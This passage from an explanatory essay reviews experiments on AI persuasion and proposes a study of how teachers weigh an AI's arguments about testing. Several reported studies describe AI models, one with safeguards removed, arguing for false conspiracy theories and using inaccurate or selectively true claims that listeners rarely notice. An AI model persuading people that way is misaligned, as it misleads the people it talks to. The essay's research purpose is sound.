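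Compared with her, the real participants followed the chatbot's right answers 47 points more often and its wrong answers at least 26 points more often. The second difference is closer to what "surrender" suggests, but it is still a rough measure because people may have consulted the chatbot on the puzzles they found hardest. Having participants write down an answer before they open the chatbot would be better.

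The score also depends on who takes the test and how hard they try. Participants who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more followed more. When Shaw and Nave added money and feedback in a later experiment, people rejected about twice as many wrong answers, so a low score may reflect a lack of effort.

Researchers can also vary the tone and keep the argument the same. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI responses that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also changed how sure people were, but made fewer people switch sides. A yes-or-no question would miss some of this, because a person can become surer of an answer without changing it. Wu and colleagues also found that many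 people who seemed to go against the AI had misunderstood which side it supported.

### Facts that people can't check

A bad argument might contain a mistake a careful reader could spot, or an invented statistic that looks just like a real one. Most large experiments on AI persuasion concern the second type, so they are harder to interpret as tests of reasoning.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model offered evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) reports that belief fell by 19.4% in a second group, compared with 2.9% among people who chatted about something else. The psychologist Robbie Sutton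 pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

In *Just the facts*, the same team tried to find out what had changed people's minds by giving 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation. Belief still fell when the AI was brief, when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when participants knew it was trying to change their minds. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without counterevidence. This suggests that people were responding to the evidence, or at least what they took to be evidence.

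*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evidence has to be true to change people's beliefs. It is a revised version of the study of misleading chatbots mentioned earlier. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The table shows how far belief moved in those three experiments on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column counts arguments against the theories as good support.

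| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Reason-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 |

In the first two experiments, people moved about as far towards false theories as away from them. In the third, they moved further away from them than towards them. This was because the AI declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations and had weaker material in the rest, not because people had become better judges. The score therefore depends on the arguments as well as on the people.

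Participants may have responded to reasons even if the score is near zero. If someone tells a man that an official inquiry found strange chemicals in the rain, he should take the claim more seriously, and he can't easily check mid-conversation whether the inquiry exists. He may be reasoning well from forged evidence. Some of the evidence was real. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the theories still rose by 5 to 12 points, presumably because the AI selected true facts that gave a false impression.

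It is unclear whether participants sensed a difference in quality. In the first two experiments they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, but in a pooled analysis of all four, they rated the AI more highly when it argued against the theories.

People were more cautious about what they would pass on. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and said whether they would share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it. With the three models that mostly followed instructions, the proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points when the AI argued for the theory, and none of these rises was statistically significant. Nobody actually posted anything, but the result suggests that some people who come to believe an AI's false claim won't pass it on.

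*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, on British policy questions, AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for ordinary people. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional canvassers did, though participants were giving away a bonus of only £1.

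Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Limiting the AI to human length and speed cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, also found that the number of claims predicts persuasion. It compared randomly assigned prompts, so differences between participants couldn't easily explain the pattern.

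Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims. Across 13 groups of conversations in the 2026 study, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Listeners hardly noticed inaccurate claims, since the share of them had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

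Being persuaded by a larger number of claims can be reasonable, since a listener who hears more facts is more likely to hear the one that answers her doubt. But she might also assume that anyone with so much to say has a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell which happened. To find out, a researcher could keep the number of claims the same and vary their relevance, which a listener can judge without looking anything up.

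### Withdrawing the evidence

A researcher can test whether a belief depends on a piece of evidence by telling people that the evidence was wrong. If that evidence was their only reason for the belief, their confidence should return to the level of similar people who never saw it.

People often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call *belief perseverance*. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 schoolgirls and 144 female students. As Anderson, Lepper and Ross describe the procedure, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters gave them false feedback on how well they had done. The experimenters later told them that the feedback had been chosen at random in advance. Participants, and observers who had watched and overheard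 the whole session, still believed to a substantial extent what the feedback had suggested about the participants' ability.

A likely explanation is that people think of further support while they still believe the feedback. A student who hears that she is good at the task may remember how quickly she noticed that her friend was unhappy, and she still remembers this after the experimenter retracts the feedback. Mara could be in the same position, since she would still remember the poetry unit if the figures in her draft turned out to be wrong.

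The test can mislead because a surviving belief may rest on an independent reason. But if the false feedback determined which memories came to mind, the new support is one-sided. A researcher can ask people in the comparison group to search their memories too, and see how often they find similar support without the false feedback.

Belief perseverance has limits. Ross and his colleagues found that false impressions of oneself mostly disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such impressions outlast their evidence. In Williams-Ceci's writing experiments, warning people that the tool was biased didn't help, but they weren't told that its arguments were false.

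In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. The belief did not seem to persevere after its evidence was discredited, but this doesn't clearly show that people had held it for reasons. Withdrawing the false evidence should only have returned them to their starting point. The rebuttal was also a persuasive argument from an AI, so some participants may have believed whatever the AI told them last. A better test would withdraw the evidence without arguing for the other side, and give a comparison group an equally long correction of something irrelevant.

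### Revealing the source

The researcher can also let people form a belief and then tell a random half of them where the argument came from. Whether they should change their minds depends on why they hold the belief. When Mara learns that her assistant has a poor record, she should lose more confidence if she never checked its argument than if she did, and the science teacher should ask her whether she checked. A researcher who counted every change of mind as a pass, or every one as a failure, would misjudge some cases.

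Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell about equally in both groups. This suggests that people responded to the arguments, though they might instead have trusted an AI and an expert equally. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being recognisable as AI, which suggests that the AI label can make a chatbot less persuasive.

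Telling people the source is biased has a clearer effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. With the strongest warning, beliefs moved 28% less than without one (0.86 instead of 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4).

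The warned participants still paid attention, writing more and arguing back more. This might be healthy scrutiny of a suspect source, or party loyalty leading them to discount good evidence. The 28% figure fits both explanations. To distinguish them, a researcher could combine the warning with good and bad arguments. Careful readers would become much harder to convince with the bad arguments and only slightly harder to convince with the good ones, while loyal partisans would resist both.

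### Asking for reasons

An interview is the most natural test, but also the easiest to pass by giving reasons that the belief doesn't rest on. Mara's furious colleague, for example, can repeat an argument that has nothing to do with why she opposes exams. In *Just the facts*, people who said they had been persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach, but people tend to give such explanations whether or not they are true.

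A new objection is harder to prepare for. The researcher might ask Mara, "If teachers spend their time on what the test covers, isn't that fine as long as it covers the right things?" Repeating the draft won't answer the objection. If she checked the draft's argument, she can reply that the test has no essay and her pupils' essays got no better. She could also concede that the argument fails for a test that covers everything worth learning. Judges who don't know whether she used an AI would score whether her reply meets the objection, not whether she wins the debate.

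A good reply shows that she understands the reasons, but not that she believes the claim because of them. The researcher should therefore also ask how confident she is before and after the objection. A strong objection should lower her confidence more than a weak one.

The test favours articulate people. It also gives lower scores to people who have forgotten the details of something they once checked carefully, or who can use an idea without being able to describe it, as some of Brinkmann's players perhaps could. A skill is better tested by giving people a new problem to solve than by asking them a new question.

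### Waiting

Finally, after participants have gone several weeks without the AI, the researcher can measure the belief again and repeat the other tests with new arguments. Participants pass if they still respond to good reasons. Keeping the belief isn't enough, since prejudices last too. Participants who have dropped the belief haven't failed if they have since heard a better argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect on these people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Psychologists usually expect opinions to fade faster if people adopted them without much thought. AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' did, so this result doesn't suggest that people thought less about what the AI told them. But the comparison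 is weak because the remaining effects are so small. These policy opinions may also have faded because people kept hearing about the issues, while a person who has dropped a conspiracy theory may seldom hear it defended.

A delay also makes it harder to rule out further help from the AI. If Mara again asks her assistant about testing in week three, her answers in week eight no longer show what she can do without it. The researcher would need to ask about such conversations or see a record of them.

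### When a low score isn't a failure of reason

People may do just as badly on these tests when the source is human. Ross's participants kept their mistaken beliefs with no AI involved, and Hackenburg's human persuaders changed more minds when they made more claims. So a low score with an AI doesn't show that AI caused the problem. Researchers need both the score with an AI and the difference between that and the score with a person. If the two scores are equally low, AI hasn't made people worse at judging arguments, but they are still judging them badly. An AI that makes three times as many claims per conversation as a person could also persuade more people by exploiting the same weakness.

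A person who sensibly accepts everything a very accurate assistant tells her will also have a reason-sensitivity of zero. To account for this, the test should vary the source's record as well as the argument, and participants have to know that record. Suppose the science teacher accepts 90% of what Mara tells him about test scores, where he knows she is usually right, and 40% of what she tells him about the school boiler, where he knows she is usually wrong. The 50-point difference shows that he has a reason to defer, even if he can't assess either argument himself.

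Value judgements are harder to test. Whether scores stop measuring what pupils know is a factual question, but whether a poetry unit is worth a few marks is a value judgement. Researchers shouldn't call an argument bad because they dislike its conclusion, but they can still use arguments with flaws that don't depend on anyone's values, such as a contradiction, a false factual premise or an irrelevant statistic. Teachers who favour testing and teachers who oppose it could rate the arguments first, and the researchers could keep only those that both groups rate similarly for quality. Researchers could also check whether people apply their reasons consistently. For example, if Mara objects to tests because pressure distorts what they measure, they could ask whether she has the same objection to lesson inspections, which she likes. Her answer would help show whether her opinions are consistent,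 though consistent opinions can still be terrible.

The most awkward objection is that a test can create what it measures. When a researcher asks the tired Mara why scores might mislead, she may think of her pupils' essays for the first time. She would then pass because she holds the belief for a good reason, although she would have failed that morning. This would benefit Mara but distort the data. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving each person only one of the more intrusive tests, chosen at random, and leaving some people untested until the end. If the beliefs of those tested earlier then differ from the beliefs of those left until the end, the testing itself had an effect.

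### Combining origin and basis

The tests show what a belief is based on, and the comparisons used to calculate an attributable share show what a machine contributed. The table combines these two questions. For Mara and her colleagues, the belief is the claim about scores.

| | Held for reasons | Not held for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Came from a machine** | Mara, if she checked; the science teacher; Brinkmann's players who could explain the machine's strategy and use it | Mara, if she was too tired to check; the furious colleague |
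| **Did not come from a machine** | The player who found the strategy without a machine | Mara's earlier tolerance of tests, if she had just picked it up from people around her |

The science teacher belongs in the left column because Mara's record bears on whether her claim is true, although he would fail a test that asked him to defend the claim. We can't place the players who followed the machine's strategy but couldn't describe it until we see what they did when the strategy stopped working.

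For a whole population, the answers to the two questions are numbers. In the authority's example, 40 of every 100 teachers in schools with the assistant believe the claim, compared with 30 of every 100 elsewhere. Suppose 24 of the 40 pass the tests, and 21 of the 30. The pass rate among believers is then 60% with the assistant and 70% without it. Although these rates are fairly close, only 3 of the 10 believers the assistant added per 100 teachers pass the tests. The other 7 hold the claim without good reasons.

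These are net figures. The assistant may also have changed how people held a belief they would have had anyway, by giving one teacher a reason she had lacked and making it unnecessary for another to think of his own. So we can't identify 3 particular teachers whom the assistant gave a reasoned belief.

### A study of Mara's case

A study of teachers like Mara could combine most of these tests. It would need about 1,000 teachers with no firm view on testing, each from a different school so that they couldn't influence one another. It could proceed as follows:

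1. Three weeks beforehand, each teacher writes down what she thinks about several school issues, and why. She names two colleagues she often talks to, and those who agree to take part answer the same questions.
2. Each teacher writes a letter to a school board about testing. The researchers assign her at random to one of five groups of 200. Two groups get help from an AI and two from an experienced teacher, through the same chat window. The fifth writes without help.
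3. In one AI group and one human group, the helper offers a sound argument. In the other two, the helper offers a flawed argument for the same conclusion.
4. Everyone rates how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that scores stop measuring what pupils know once a school's standing depends on them.
5. During the next week, each teacher discusses her letter with her two colleagues.
6. A week later, half the teachers in each helped group learn that the figures in their drafts were wrong. The other half receive a correction of an unimportant detail.
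7. After eight weeks, the teachers rate the claim again and answer a new objection without help. The colleagues rate it, give their reasons, and then learn about the wrong figures and rate it once more.

The flaw has to be one a teacher could notice. The sound argument might describe a school where scores rose while the same pupils' essays got no better. The flawed one would describe the same rise in scores and then cite poor essays by older pupils who never took the test. Both could use provisional figures that the school later corrected, so the researchers wouldn't have to invent a mistake. They would still need the participants' consent to receive some wrong information and would have to give everyone, including the colleagues, a full correction at the end.

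The AI and the human helpers would have the same limits on length and speed, and would tell the teachers truthfully whether they were AI or human. This makes the comparison fair, but the limits remove the advantage that made AI so persuasive in Hackenburg's experiments. A larger study could add a group whose AI had no such limits.

If teachers' ratings vary by about 18 points after adjusting for the teachers' earlier opinions, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a reason-sensitivity of 5 points for either source, or a difference of 7 points between the sources. It would need more teachers if many dropped out, and it couldn't detect an effect as small as the 2 points that Hackenburg found after several months.

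The results for the colleagues would be less certain. In Hackenburg's study, AI limited to human speed moved opinions by about 10 points. If a third of that effect carried over to the colleagues, their opinions would move by about 3 points, roughly the smallest change the study could detect with 2,000 colleagues. The researchers would also have asked the teachers to talk to the colleagues, so the study couldn't show how often people like Mara pass on an argument unprompted.

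The experiment could show what happens to the reasons for a claim when a teacher passes it on to colleagues. If teachers were more likely to accept the sound argument, but their colleagues believed the claim equally whichever argument the teacher had read, the quality of the argument would have stopped mattering after one conversation. Some colleagues, like the science teacher, might still have a good reason to trust the person who told them. The researchers could check this by asking what each colleague believed in week eight if the teacher had learned in week three that the figures were wrong. Mara, for example, might have lowered her own confidence that day but not thought to tell her colleagues.
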